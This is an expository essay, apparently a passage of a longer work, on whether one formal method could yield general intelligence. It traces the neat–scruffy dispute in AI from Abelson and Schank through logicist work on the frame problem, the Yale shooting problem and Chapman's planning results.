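# Whether a single formal method could yield general intelligence: the neats, the scruffies and the evidence since

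## The neats, the scruffies and what they disagreed about

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people need intelligence to do. For most of the field's history, researchers have disagreed about whether one formal method could produce general intelligence. General intelligence is the ability to do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can, such as playing chess, following a story, planning a journey or picking up a new trade. A formal method is a way of building AI based on a single mathematical framework, such as logical deduction. "Neats" hope that one such method, extended and improved, will yield general intelligence. "Scruffies" hold that it needs many different mechanisms, which people will have to find by trial and error.

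### Where the words came from

The terms "neat" and "scruffy" entered the literature in a speech to the Cognitive Science Society by the Yale psychologist Robert Abelson. In *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, Abelson (1981) said the young discipline already had an identity crisis. Some of its members wanted above all to study the mind, which is messy, and others wanted above all to be exact. He borrowed the terms for this clash from an "unnamed but easily guessable colleague", who thought that most human quarrels set neats against scruffies. Neats value order and predictability most, while scruffies enjoy the "rough-and-tumble" and take life as they find it. The colleague was Roger Schank, Abelson's main collaborator, according to Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 4.4*, and most others who have told the story.

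The date is less certain. An internet newsgroup thread from January 1996, *who first used "scruffy" and "neat"?* (Engelson, Hirst and colleagues, 1996), did not settle it. Drew McDermott of Yale had always seen Abelson credited and guessed "more like 1980". Marvin Minsky, who had led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), remembered Abelson's paper but not its year. The British researcher Aaron Sloman remembered hearing the talk in 1981 and thought that Abelson had credited Schank. Two later histories point to earlier use. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) says that Schank apparently first used the words in the 1970s, and *Neat Versus Scruffy* (Poirier, 2025) finds researchers in the United States and Europe using such labels throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers probably used the words informally for some years before Abelson published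 them in a proceedings volume.

The quarrel is older than its name. Abelson, in *The Reasoner and the Inferencer Don't Talk Much to Each Other*, had already complained of two separate traditions in language research, one attached to the word "reasoning" and the other to "inference". Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, dated more than thirty disputes that had divided the field or cut it off from its neighbours. His list does not include neat against scruffy, but it does include the disputes that went into it: "power versus generality" (1965 to 1975), "search versus knowledge" (1965 to 1980), and "procedural versus declarative representation" (from 1970), which concerned whether to store knowledge as instructions or as statements. Abelson's terms combined these technical disputes with a difference of temperament. A researcher can prefer elegant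 methods without believing that one method will be enough, and some of the later confusion comes from treating the preference and the belief as the same thing.

### The laboratories of the 1970s

Sloman's 1996 recollection also gives the usual account of where each camp worked. Researchers at Stanford University and nearby SRI, a research institute, relied on logic, theorem provers and general-purpose planners. At MIT, under Minsky and Seymour Papert, the prevailing view was that clean general methods could not work and that a program needed extensive knowledge of its subject. Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, complained that the building blocks of most existing theories were "too minute, local, and unstructured" to explain common sense. Yale became the other scruffy centre when Schank joined Abelson there. Sloman notes that there were exceptions. Schank had come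 from Stanford, and David Marr tried to develop a neat theory of vision at MIT.

The best-known neat was John McCarthy of Stanford, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" for a workshop held in 1956. He wanted to reduce intelligent acts to axioms and logical relationships. SRI's robot Shakey is an example of this approach in practice. It was a wheeled machine with a television camera, a range finder and bump detectors, and it moved among a few rooms containing large objects. Nilsson, who helped to build it, describes three levels of programs. The lowest drove the motors and collected the sensor readings, the middle carried out single actions such as moving to a given spot, and the top made plans. The planner, STRIPS, was given statements about the world (the robot is in room 1, a door joins room 1 to room 2, the box is in room 2) and a list of possible actions. For each action,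 the list gave the statements that had to be true beforehand and the statements that the action would make true or false. STRIPS then looked for a sequence of actions that would make the goal statement true. The procedure was attractive because it was not specific to doors or boxes, and with different facts and actions it could, in principle, plan the work of a warehouse.

MIT's showpiece was SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd wrote for his doctoral thesis. A user typed English sentences about a simulated table of toy blocks, and the program moved the blocks or answered questions about them. When told to grasp the pyramid when there were three, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. A few sentences later, after the conversation had singled out one pyramid, it understood the same command. Winograd had put the knowledge of grammar, word meanings and blocks into small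 procedures that could call one another at any time, so the program could check half a sentence against the state of the table before reading the rest. Researchers were impressed, but Winograd soon left this line of work. Nilsson suggests he may have done so after seeing how much knowledge even a table of blocks required.

At Yale, Schank and Abelson studied how people understand stories about everyday life. They proposed that people use "scripts", stereotyped sequences of events, to fill in what a story leaves out. In their standard example, a restaurant customer enters, reads the menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If John orders lasagne in a coffee shop but then has to order something else, presumably lasagne was on the menu and the kitchen has run out. Yale's program SAM worked from such scripts. Abelson, who cheerfully called the Yale point of view "quintessentially scruffy", acknowledged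 SAM's weakness. A prankish programmer could write a restaurant script in which the customer eats the check and gives the food to the cashier, and SAM would have no means of rejecting it, because all its knowledge of restaurants came from the people who wrote its scripts.

Critics disliked this. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whom Wardrip-Fruin quotes, objected that Schank had never shown the scheme to be more than a set of heuristics, rules of thumb that often work but carry no guarantee, suited to particular kinds of example. But Wardrip-Fruin also points out that the Yale group was rephrasing newspaper reports and translating between languages when MIT was celebrating programs that understood stacks of blocks.

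In a 1983 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Nils Nilsson argued that the field needed both camps, though he was not quite neutral. He thought that much of what a program knows should take the form of logic-like statements, and gave ad hoc structures a smaller place, mostly where the subject itself supplied them. AI Magazine printed the address in *Vol. 4 No. 4* (1983), followed by a reply of sorts from Alex Pentland and Martin Fischler, also of SRI, titled "A More Rational View of Logic, Or, Up Against the Wall, Logic Imperialists!" They too expected deduction to have a role, but a more modest one. *Pluralizing Logics*, the abstract of a 2018 conference talk, describes researchers from both traditions who worked on technical ways to combine the two approaches. In the later book Nilsson divided the labour differently, with scruffies exploring beyond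 the edge of established theory and neats codifying what they find so that others can learn it. That is sensible advice for running a young science, but it doesn't settle whether the finished theory would contain one method or hundreds.

### Three candidates for the one method

The neats' first choice was logical deduction, in which people write down facts and rules in a precise notation and a program derives what follows from them. Given "every package in the van is for Leeds" and "this package is in the van", it derives that this package is for Leeds. The rules of inference don't depend on what the statements are about, so the same program can work on packages, geometry or law. If the starting statements are true and the inference rules are sound, the conclusions are true. No other method offers so strong a guarantee, but somebody has to supply the statements.

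Optimisation starts from a score instead of from facts. The designer writes a formula that gives every possible solution a number, and a program searches for the solution with the best number. For a delivery firm, the solutions are routes and the score might be total distance, where lower is better. The simplest search is hill-climbing, in which the program repeatedly makes a small change and keeps it if the score improves. Like a walker in fog who always steps uphill, the program may end up on a minor peak, with a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Much of the research is about ways around this problem. Optimisation can look like a complete theory of intelligence because so many goals, from winning a game to making a profit, seem to allow a score.

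A neural network is a large formula, loosely modeled on the brain, made up of many simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to other units. The weights determine whether the network turns a photograph into noise or a correct label. Nobody knows the right weights in advance, so a training program searches for them. It runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process a great many times. In symbols, each step changes a weight *w* to *w* − *η* × (∂*L*/∂*w*), where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the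 loss changes as that weight changes, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Back-propagation is the efficient way to compute all those rates at once. Nilsson, in his history, credits it to a chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in a widely read pair of volumes from 1986. Training a network therefore means optimising its weights, with the loss as the score. The rule for adjusting the weights fits on one line, but the trained network may be very hard to understand. Sloman had already remarked on this combination of neat mathematics and scruffy behaviour in the networks of the 1980s, and it is one reason the two camps later swapped labels.

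A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text. Suppose the text runs "the customer paid the cashier and left the" and the next word is "restaurant". If the network gave that word a probability of one half, the loss is −ln(0.5), about 0.7; if it gave the word one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on text about every subject people write about. To produce text, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Developers then post-train the model, using examples, human judgements or rewards on tasks to make it a useful assistant. Without anyone writing it, a language model acquires something that serves the same purpose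 as the restaurant script Schank and Abelson wrote by hand.

### The hope and the rebuttal

Neats hope that one method can produce general intelligence because very different tasks can have the same underlying form. A proof, a travel plan and a diagnosis can all be deductions from what is already known, or searches for the best-scoring answer. A method that handles the form will handle every task that has it, including tasks its inventors never thought of. Science offers encouraging precedents, such as the few laws of motion that cover both planets and cannonballs. Neats accept that their present method falls short, but they expect its failures to have general remedies, such as a richer logic, a better search or a larger network, so that each improvement helps with many tasks at once.

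Scruffies answer that theorists find a common form because they pick tasks that have it. Abelson illustrated this with anthropologists in the 1950s, who found that a few components, such as sex and generation, exactly described the kinship terms of different societies. They hoped to analyse the rest of culture and language in the same way, but hardly anything outside kinship terms and pronouns turned out to be so orderly. Scruffies think intelligence is as disorderly as the rest of language. In their view, seeing, talking, planning and judging other people's moods are largely unrelated problems, solving one helps little with the others, and a method meant to cover them all will leave the hard part of each to whoever applies it. Scruffies need not reject formal methods altogether. Minsky's later essay *Logical vs. Analogical* gives neat techniques a place inside a larger system, with "scruffier"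 machinery to connect them to the purpose at hand.

Anyone who predicts when general intelligence will arrive takes a position, knowingly or not, on whether one method is enough. If it is, the date depends on how fast that method improves and how quickly people can supply it with computing power and data. A forecaster can measure and extrapolate both, and progress on one kind of task is evidence about the others. If intelligence is instead a long list of separate problems, the date depends on the problem that takes longest to solve. Success at chess or mathematics is then little evidence about the problems that remain, and since nobody has the full list, a curve that has risen smoothly for ten years may reflect progress on only the easiest ones.

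## Five separate claims inside the dispute

People who call a researcher a neat may mean different things. According to *neats vs. scruffies*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the label "tangles together two separate issues". One is whether a program should reason the way people say they reason, and the other is whether logic is better than looser methods picked up from experience. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, separates the techniques each camp used from its reasons for using them. A researcher can choose either logic or numerical approximation, whether or not they want to explain intelligence.

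The dispute involves at least five claims, which concern sufficiency, uniformity, intelligibility, the source of a system's content, and research practice. A neat is someone who hopes the sufficiency claim is true. Neats often hold the other four claims too, but need not hold any of them.

### What each claim amounts to

Sufficiency is the claim that one formal method, extended and improved, would yield general intelligence. The claim doesn't require the resulting mind to be simple. A single learning procedure, run for long enough, might produce a mind with hundreds of different parts that nobody could understand, as evolution arguably did.

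Uniformity is the claim that the finished system has only one kind of mechanism. A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation is uniform in this sense, but nobody considers it a step towards general intelligence.

Intelligibility is the claim that people can use a theory to derive what the system will do, or to prove things about it. This doesn't require uniformity, since an airliner has thousands of unlike parts and engineers can still calculate how it will fly. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly put theory first in the study of vision but expected to need many theories. He wanted researchers to work out what a computation achieves, and why, before choosing an algorithm for it. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its component frequencies, has one theory and several algorithms. Marr said that problems of this sort had a "Type 1"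 theory. Others might have only a "Type 2" theory, in which many processes act at once and their interaction is "its own simplest description". He suggested protein folding as an example, because only a few of the possible interactions matter at any moment but those few are decisive, so a simplified theory is likely to leave out something crucial. He suspected that separating a figure from its background was another example. He also expected the visual system to have separate modules for motion, depth and colour, and saw no reason why a single theory should cover them all.

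In the newsgroup thread by Engelson and colleagues, Aaron Sloman offered a neat theory of why working minds must be scruffy. An intelligent system has to act quickly, so it stores its conclusions for reuse. Some will be wrong, because the world changes and the system sees only part of it. Finding every contradiction in a large store takes too long, and so does tracing everything that depended on a mistake. Errors therefore accumulate, and the system patches them when they cause trouble. The theory explains why such a system will be messy, but nobody could use it to predict what a particular one will do next.

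The claim about the source of content is that a system gets its skills by applying the method to data or experience, not from knowledge, rules or task-specific mechanisms that people build in by hand. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two old views of intelligence. In one, intelligence is a collection of skills, each for its own task. Minsky's 1968 definition of AI, making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them, fits this view, and a large collection of separate programs could satisfy it. In the other, intelligence is a general ability to learn new skills. Alan Turing, for example, compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong about people.

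The distinction between a collection of skills and a general learner does not fully match the one between scruffies and neats. Chollet describes McCarthy, a neat, as a rare advocate of generality who nevertheless thought the key to it was a better knowledge base. McCarthy could believe that one method would be enough while expecting people to write down much of the knowledge it worked on. Conversely, a spam filter learns from examples, though nobody expects it to become generally intelligent.

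The claim about research practice is that theory should come before trial and error. Unlike the others, it concerns how people work rather than what they build. A field can settle on one method without a theory of why it works, simply because the method keeps outperforming the alternatives. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, connect the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, to benchmarking, which ranks methods by their scores on shared tests. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture" and argue that it has brought great achievements while holding back work on problems such as explaining what the models do.

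The five claims are logically separate, but in practice a researcher's view on one often affects their views on the others. For example, researchers who insist on theory first tend to choose methods they can prove things about, whether or not those methods are the most promising.

### Five cases

Four artificial systems and the brain show how some of the claims can be true while others are false. Cyc is Douglas Lenat's project, begun in 1984, to write down common sense in one logical language. The chess program looks ahead through possible moves and uses a trained neural network to judge the positions it reaches. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns from experience and seeks reward, and no real computer could run it exactly.

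| Case | Sufficiency | Uniformity | Intelligibility | Content from the method | Theory first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Not shown | Yes, in its language | Yes, for single conclusions | No, people enter the facts | No |
| Chess program | No, it only plays chess | No, search plus a network | Search yes, network no | Partly; people supply the rules and the search | Partly |
| Large language model | In dispute | In design yes, after training unclear | Very little | Mostly, from text that people wrote | No |
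| AIXI | Arguably, with unlimited compute | Yes | Yes, through theorems | Yes, apart from the reward | Yes |
| Human brain | In dispute | In dispute | Very little so far | Partly inborn, partly learned | No, evolution used trial and error |

Some of these entries need justifying. Anyone can trace one of Cyc's conclusions back to the statements it was deduced from, but it is much harder to foresee everything that millions of statements jointly imply. Cyc also gets a "no" for theory first, even though it uses logic, because Lenat treated the work as an experiment. He and Edward Feigenbaum, a founder of expert systems, warned that introducing mathematics too early, or practising it on toy problems, would remove real-world details that later turned out to matter.

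The language model is nearly the reverse. Every step of its arithmetic is exact, but no theory lets its developers predict whether it will answer a given legal question correctly, so they have to run it to find out.

AIXI comes closest to satisfying all five claims, and it is the one case that nobody can build.

### Why the labels changed sides

Cyc is neat and a language model is scruffy if "neat" means intelligible, but the labels switch if it means that the method supplies the content. Much of the confusion over who won comes from people applying different criteria from the table.

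Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the best-known example. In the first edition, in 1995, they used speech recognition to illustrate a major change in the field. Researchers in the 1970s had tried many ad hoc designs, which were fragile and demonstrated on a few chosen examples. By the 1990s hidden Markov models were taking over. These statistical models treat the sounds of speech as evidence about a sequence of unobserved states. They had a rigorous mathematical theory behind them, and researchers trained them on large collections of real speech. In a footnote, Russell and Norvig reported that some people had called the change "a victory of the neats", and left open whether a new scruffy idea would upset it. In the 2020 edition they wrote that the emphasis on deep learning "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

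The two footnotes mostly describe a difference in research practice, so they don't show that the evidence on whether one method is enough reversed in twenty-five years. Russell and Norvig defined neats as people who think AI theories should have a rigorous mathematical grounding, and scruffies as people who would rather try many ideas, write some programs and see what works. Hidden Markov models and deep networks both get their content by training on data, and deep learning went further in replacing hand-built parts. If the two camps are instead distinguished by where a system's content comes from, the supposed resurgence of the scruffies continued the victory of the neats.

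Gonçalves and Cozman (2021), in *The Future of AI: Neat or Scruffy?*, sort researchers into three groups by their aims. The neats want to reproduce the rational side of intelligence through sound reasoning. One group of scruffies, including Minsky, studies the mind as an empirical science. The other group, the "system builders", will use whatever techniques perform well. It includes Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward. Both men favour general learning methods over hand-building, and Sutton is among the best-known defenders of that position. Gonçalves and Cozman call them scruffy because neither puts understanding first. The paper places Lenat among the neats because he cared about sound derivation, although Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, had called his Cyc project "a determinedly scruffy enterprise". Both classifications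 are reasonable because they use different criteria.

### The "alchemy" exchange

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time prize for an older paper at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become "alchemy". Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his complaint as being that the field has a growing number of tricks that work well in practice but that hardly anyone understands. Alchemists also made useful discoveries, and the blog's author had often compared cryptography to alchemy in the period before it had a modern theory. Rahimi was worried because such systems were already being used in healthcare and public debate, and he wanted them to rest on verified knowledge.

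LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, replied that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked well in many situations, and turned to methods with proofs. They did so because the loss function of a neural network can have many separate low points, and they had no guarantee that training would find a good one. LeCun compared them to a man who looks for his lost car keys under a street light, knowing that he dropped them somewhere else.

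LeCun's history is good evidence against insisting on theory first, because the field lost years of work on what became its most successful method by doing so. It is weaker evidence that neural networks will be enough for general intelligence, because a method can be far better than its rivals and still not produce it.

The two sides were closer than the word "alchemy" suggested. Recht (2017), in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, explained that by rigour he and Rahimi mainly meant better experiments, not more mathematical theory. They wanted controlled tests that isolate why something works, whereas the field too often settled for beating a benchmark. In one of their examples, engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of the loss, can train it. A different optimiser may then reach a low training error sooner but do worse on new examples. Recht concluded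 that back-propagation is not special as a learning method, and that people have selected models that happen to suit it. If so, some of the success credited to one elegant procedure is due to years of trial and error around it. The two sides were arguing about research practice and intelligibility, and neither proposed going back to hand-written rules.

### The triviality problem

Sufficiency also needs careful wording, because on a loose reading it is almost certainly true but uninformative. Cyc, the chess program and the language model can all run on the same processor, as long sequences of the same few kinds of instruction, so at that level each is already "one formalism". The Church–Turing thesis generalises the point by holding that a Turing machine, a very simple mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation. *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* notes that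 the thesis cannot be proved, but that nobody has built a machine that can compute more, and there is no evidence that people can. If intelligence is computation, then any ordinary programming language is sufficient for it. A scruffy can accept this and still build a system from many unrelated programs, all written in Python.

The neats' own candidates have the same problem. A neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate almost any continuous function, given enough units and the right weights. But the number of units needed may be impractically large, and the theorem doesn't show how to find the weights. Marr noted that exhaustive search is, in principle, a complete theory of how to play chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, counting both players, so the search would have to examine roughly 35⁸⁰, or 10¹²³,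 continuations.

The hope for a single method is meaningful only if neats say how much work the method would leave for people. If a system must learn *n* tasks, the human work is *H* = *F* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ, where *F* is the one-time work of developing the method and each *c* is the extra work of fitting it to one task, by writing facts, collecting examples or designing a score. With a programming language, each *c* is all the work of writing another program. Neats should predict that *c* becomes small as the method improves, even for new tasks, while scruffies should predict that it stays large for each new kind of task, however much work goes into *F*.

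Training data has to count as part of the work put into each task. Chollet points out that experimenters can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, which hides how poorly the system generalises. A company that commissions ten thousand worked tax returns to train its model has done separate work on tax, even if nobody wrote a rule.

A neat must also say how much compute and data the method may use, or exhaustive search will qualify, and must limit what counts as an extension, or no failure could count against the method. If a language model plays chess badly and its developers attach a chess program, they have added a second method. If they train the same network on more games, they have extended the original method, though they have still done work specifically for chess. A harder case is a model that, when asked to play, writes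 its own chess program and runs it. The resulting system is not uniform, because it contains two quite different mechanisms, but it does what a neat hoped for, because no person had to work on chess to add the second one.

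## Logic as the single method

Logic had the clearest division of labour of the neats' three candidates. People would state the facts, and one program would deduce what followed from them. Fitting the method to each new task should then take less work over time, because many tasks share the same facts. Researchers who held this view became known as logicists.

### The advice taker

John McCarthy presented the plan in November 1958 at a symposium at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, England. The printed version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), described a program called the advice taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce further sentences from them. Whenever it deduced an imperative, it would carry it out. A person could improve the program by telling it something new, with little need to know how it worked or what it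 already contained. McCarthy said that a program had common sense if it deduced for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of its knowledge. He designed the advice taker with Marvin Minsky, who later became one of logic's best-known critics. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky paired it with a new programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions, which became Lisp.

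McCarthy's example was a trip to the airport. The program is given the facts that it is at a desk, that the desk and a car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county. It is also given general rules: one can walk between two places in the home and drive between two places in the county, and going somewhere puts one there. From these premises and the goal of being at the airport, it deduces that it should walk to the car. In the discussion afterwards, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel doubted that this conclusion followed, because a taxi might be cheaper or the traveller might do better to cancel the flight. The premises showed a way to reach the airport, but they did not rule out better ways or obstacles such as a flat tyre. Logicists spent much of the next thirty years working on this gap between premises and conclusion.

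### What an action leaves alone

To plan, a program has to reason about change. In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out a notation for this, the situation calculus. A situation is an interval in which nothing changes. T(*f*, *s*) means that fact *f* is true in situation *s*, and Result(*e*, *s*) is the situation that follows when event *e* happens in *s*. In their account of the notation, Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, use the example of a man called John who wakes up. One sentence describes the effect of waking:

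For every *s*, T(awake, Result(wake-up, *s*)).

If S₀ is the starting situation, the program can deduce that John is awake in Result(wake-up, S₀). Then he eats breakfast. A person would assume that he is still awake, but the program cannot deduce it until somebody adds a statement that a man who is awake before breakfast is awake after it. McCarthy and Hayes called such statements frame axioms, and the need to write so many of them is the frame problem.

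Suppose a household robot has 100 actions and there are 100 facts that can change, which makes 10,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes two facts, 200 statements cover all the changes, and another 9,800 are needed to say what each action leaves unchanged, for example that opening the fridge does not change the color of the hall. Adding knowledge also takes more work the more the program already knows, although McCarthy had meant the advice taker to make it easy. Anyone who adds a 101st fact must consider it against all 100 actions and may have to write nearly 100 more statements.

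STRIPS, Shakey's planner, avoided the frame problem by not using logic to work out what an action changed. When it simulated an action, it changed only the statements listed for that action and kept everything else. This was quick, but the lists had to name every effect. If the robot moved a box with a lamp on it, the program still recorded the lamp in its old position unless someone had specified that moving the box moved the lamp.

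### Conclusions that a reasoner can withdraw

People seem to manage with one assumption, that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Ordinary logic can't handle this kind of "unless" because it is monotonic, which means that a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when another premise is added. In default reasoning, a reasoner draws a conclusion because they know of nothing against it, and withdraws it if they learn of an exception. In Hanks and McDermott's example, a student who meets an advisor on Thursdays expects a meeting next Thursday, without proof that the day will be typical, and drops the expectation on hearing that the advisor will be away.

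By about 1980 AI researchers had three logics of this kind: Raymond Reiter's default logic, McCarthy's circumscription, and the nonmonotonic logic of Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. Philosophers had been writing about such reasoning since the 1950s, as John Pollock recounts in *Defeasible Reasoning*, but the AI researchers did not know of that work and rediscovered the idea through the frame problem.

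With circumscription, McCarthy hoped to replace all the frame axioms with one:

If T(*f*, *s*), and *f* is not abnormal with respect to *e* in *s*, then T(*f*, Result(*e*, *s*)).

The program then assumes as few abnormalities as it can. More exactly, a model is a complete story that makes all the sentences true, and it is minimal if no other model has only some of its abnormalities. The program may conclude whatever is true in every minimal model. The rule didn't need to mention breakfast or fridges, and it looked like a general theory of "normally".

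### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, both at Yale, tried this on a very small case, which they described in four sentences. The first three were that a person is alive in S₀, that the gun is loaded after anyone loads it, and that if the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the person dead and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot. The fourth was the general rule above. In the example, someone loads the gun, waits, and then shoots.

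Reasoning forwards in time gives the expected story. There is no reason to think that loading the gun affects the person or that waiting affects the gun, so the person is still alive and the gun still loaded when the shot is fired. The shot kills the person, and this change from alive to dead is the only abnormality.

But the logic also allows reasoning backwards from the end. If nothing abnormal happens at the shot, the person survives, so by the third sentence the gun cannot have been loaded when it was fired. It was loaded after the first step, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which is the only abnormality in this version of events.

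| Story | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded | Dead | Being alive, at the shot |
| Unwanted | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded | Alive | Being loaded, during the wait |

Every story must contain an abnormality, because without one the gun would stay loaded through the wait and, by the third sentence, the shot would be abnormal. Both stories are therefore minimal, and the program can conclude nothing more about the victim than "alive or dead". Hanks and McDermott found the same result in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own, and changing the notation for time did not affect it.

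Two repairs appeared almost at once. Yoav Shoham, also at Yale, proposed preferring the stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which rules out the story in which the gun unloads itself. Vladimir Lifschitz, a colleague of McCarthy's, extended circumscription so that a user could specify the order in which to minimise abnormalities. Hanks and McDermott accepted that both worked on this example but thought they defeated the purpose of the exercise, because the answer now came from the preference for late abnormalities, which people had chosen because they already knew which answer they wanted.

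The preference for assuming that things stay unchanged as long as possible is not always right either. If years pass between loading a gun and pulling the trigger, it is reasonable to suppose that the gun is no longer loaded. An owner who returns after a week to find a parked car gone has no reason to think that it vanished in the last minute. Researchers had hoped that one short rule would capture what people mean by "normally", whatever the subject, but it did not.

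### Reiter's solution and its price

In 1991 Reiter, at the University of Toronto, published a solution that used ordinary deduction for the predictions themselves. Instead of asking what each action leaves alone, the author of the axioms takes each fact in turn and lists every way in which it can become true or stop being true. The result is a successor-state axiom. For the shooting problem, two are enough:

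- T(loaded, Result(*e*, *s*)) if and only if *e* is "load", or T(loaded, *s*) and *e* is not "unload".
- T(alive, Result(*e*, *s*)) if and only if T(alive, *s*), and it is not the case that *e* is "shoot" and T(loaded, *s*).

Loading the gun makes it loaded, and waiting does not unload it, so the shot kills. No other outcome is consistent with the axioms. The household robot needs about 100 axioms for its facts and another 100 for the conditions under which each action is possible, instead of nearly 10,000.

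The drawback of "if and only if" is that whoever writes the axiom must have thought of everything that could change the fact. If a child can take the bullets out, a new sentence stating this contradicts the axiom about the gun, so someone has to replace the axiom. A program can compile the replacement from a revised list of effects, but it does so outside the deduction, and the list must still be complete.

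Lecture slides by Brachman and Levesque (2005) list further limits of the basic situation calculus: it cannot represent durations, simultaneous actions, continuous motion, or events that the program has not been told about. Researchers later relaxed several of these limits. Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter, for example, built a programming language for agents on top of the solution. Its interpreter updates the model of the world, and a person writes the procedures that the agents follow.

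The frame problem, in its original form, had a logical solution. The damage to McCarthy's programme was to the idea that a system could be improved just by telling it more.

### Chapman's planner

David Chapman, a graduate student at MIT, describes in *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985) how he wanted a planner to use as a component of something else and decided to copy NOAH, which had a good reputation. After four readings of the description and three misconceived implementations, he had one that worked, "but no idea why". He thought that neat and scruffy research on a subject should alternate, and that planning was due for a neat phase.

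Planning for several goals at once is difficult because the steps interfere with each other. For example, blocks *a* and *b* are on a table, and *c* is on top of *a*. The goal is a tower with *a* on *b* and *b* on *c*, and a hand can move only one block at a time. Putting *b* on *c* first leaves *a* trapped underneath. Clearing *a* and putting it on *b* first means that *b* can no longer move. Earl Sacerdoti designed NOAH to leave the order of the steps open until there was a reason to fix it. A half-finished plan of this kind allows a huge number of possible orderings, so the planner needs a quick way to tell what will be true in all of them.

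Chapman found an exact test for whether a fact is certain to hold at a given point in a plan. Some earlier step, or the starting situation, must be certain to establish the fact, and any earlier step that might undo it must be certain to be followed by another that restores it before that point. The test's running time grows only as a fixed power of the number of steps, although the number of possible orderings grows exponentially. Chapman built a planner called TWEAK around the test and proved that any plan it returned was correct, and that no plan existed if it reported failure or ran forever. Later researchers found a mistake in a companion test for what might be true, but TWEAK does not depend on that test. Chapman also showed that earlier planners, though they looked very different, had all worked in essentially the same way.

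This is about as good a result as a neat could ask for, but Chapman also proved that it does not extend to actions whose effects depend on the situation. TWEAK, like STRIPS, requires someone to list all of an action's effects, which are the same wherever the action happens. Suppose that block *d* has room for two others, and that a plan puts *a*, *b* and *c* on it in no fixed order. Neither *b* nor *c* fills *d* by itself, so the test finds no step that would keep *a* off, even though *b* and *c* together leave no room for it if they go first.

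Chapman's intractability theorem applies to planners that can describe any of three kinds of action: those with conditional effects, those whose effects depend on the situation, and those with side effects the planner must derive. For such a planner, deciding whether a fact is certain to hold in a plan whose steps are not fully ordered is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. No known algorithm is guaranteed to solve an NP-hard problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

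The proof encodes a logical formula as a plan. Each variable in the formula gets a step that makes it true. The variable is true during a later checking stage if that step comes before it, and false if the step comes after, so the possible orderings cover every combination of values. In the checking stage, conditional steps evaluate the formula. A particular fact is certain to hold at the end of the plan exactly when the formula is true for every combination, so a quick test for whether a fact is certain to hold would also be a quick test for whether a formula is always true.

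Chapman saw three ways to deal with the problem: hope that the cases met in practice are easy, accept planners that are sometimes wrong, or give up on complete generality. He preferred the last, and suggested giving a planner special tests for a few dozen patterns that recur in many subjects, such as a resource that some actions use up. Many large planning problems are manageable, so his theorem is a weaker obstacle in practice than it may sound. A neural network that had to answer the same question correctly every time would face the same obstacle, so it is not specific to logic. Learned planners mostly avoid it by accepting some mistakes.

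### McDermott changes sides

McDermott had been a logicist himself. Besides the nonmonotonic logic, he had tried to extend deduction to continuous change and an open future in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982). His paper *A Critique of Pure Reason* appeared with replies in *Computational Intelligence* in 1987. David Israel of SRI opened his reply, *On McDermott's First Critique* (1987), by comparing McDermott to an ex-Communist who is fiercer than any born conservative, though he thought McDermott too reasonable to fit the description fully.

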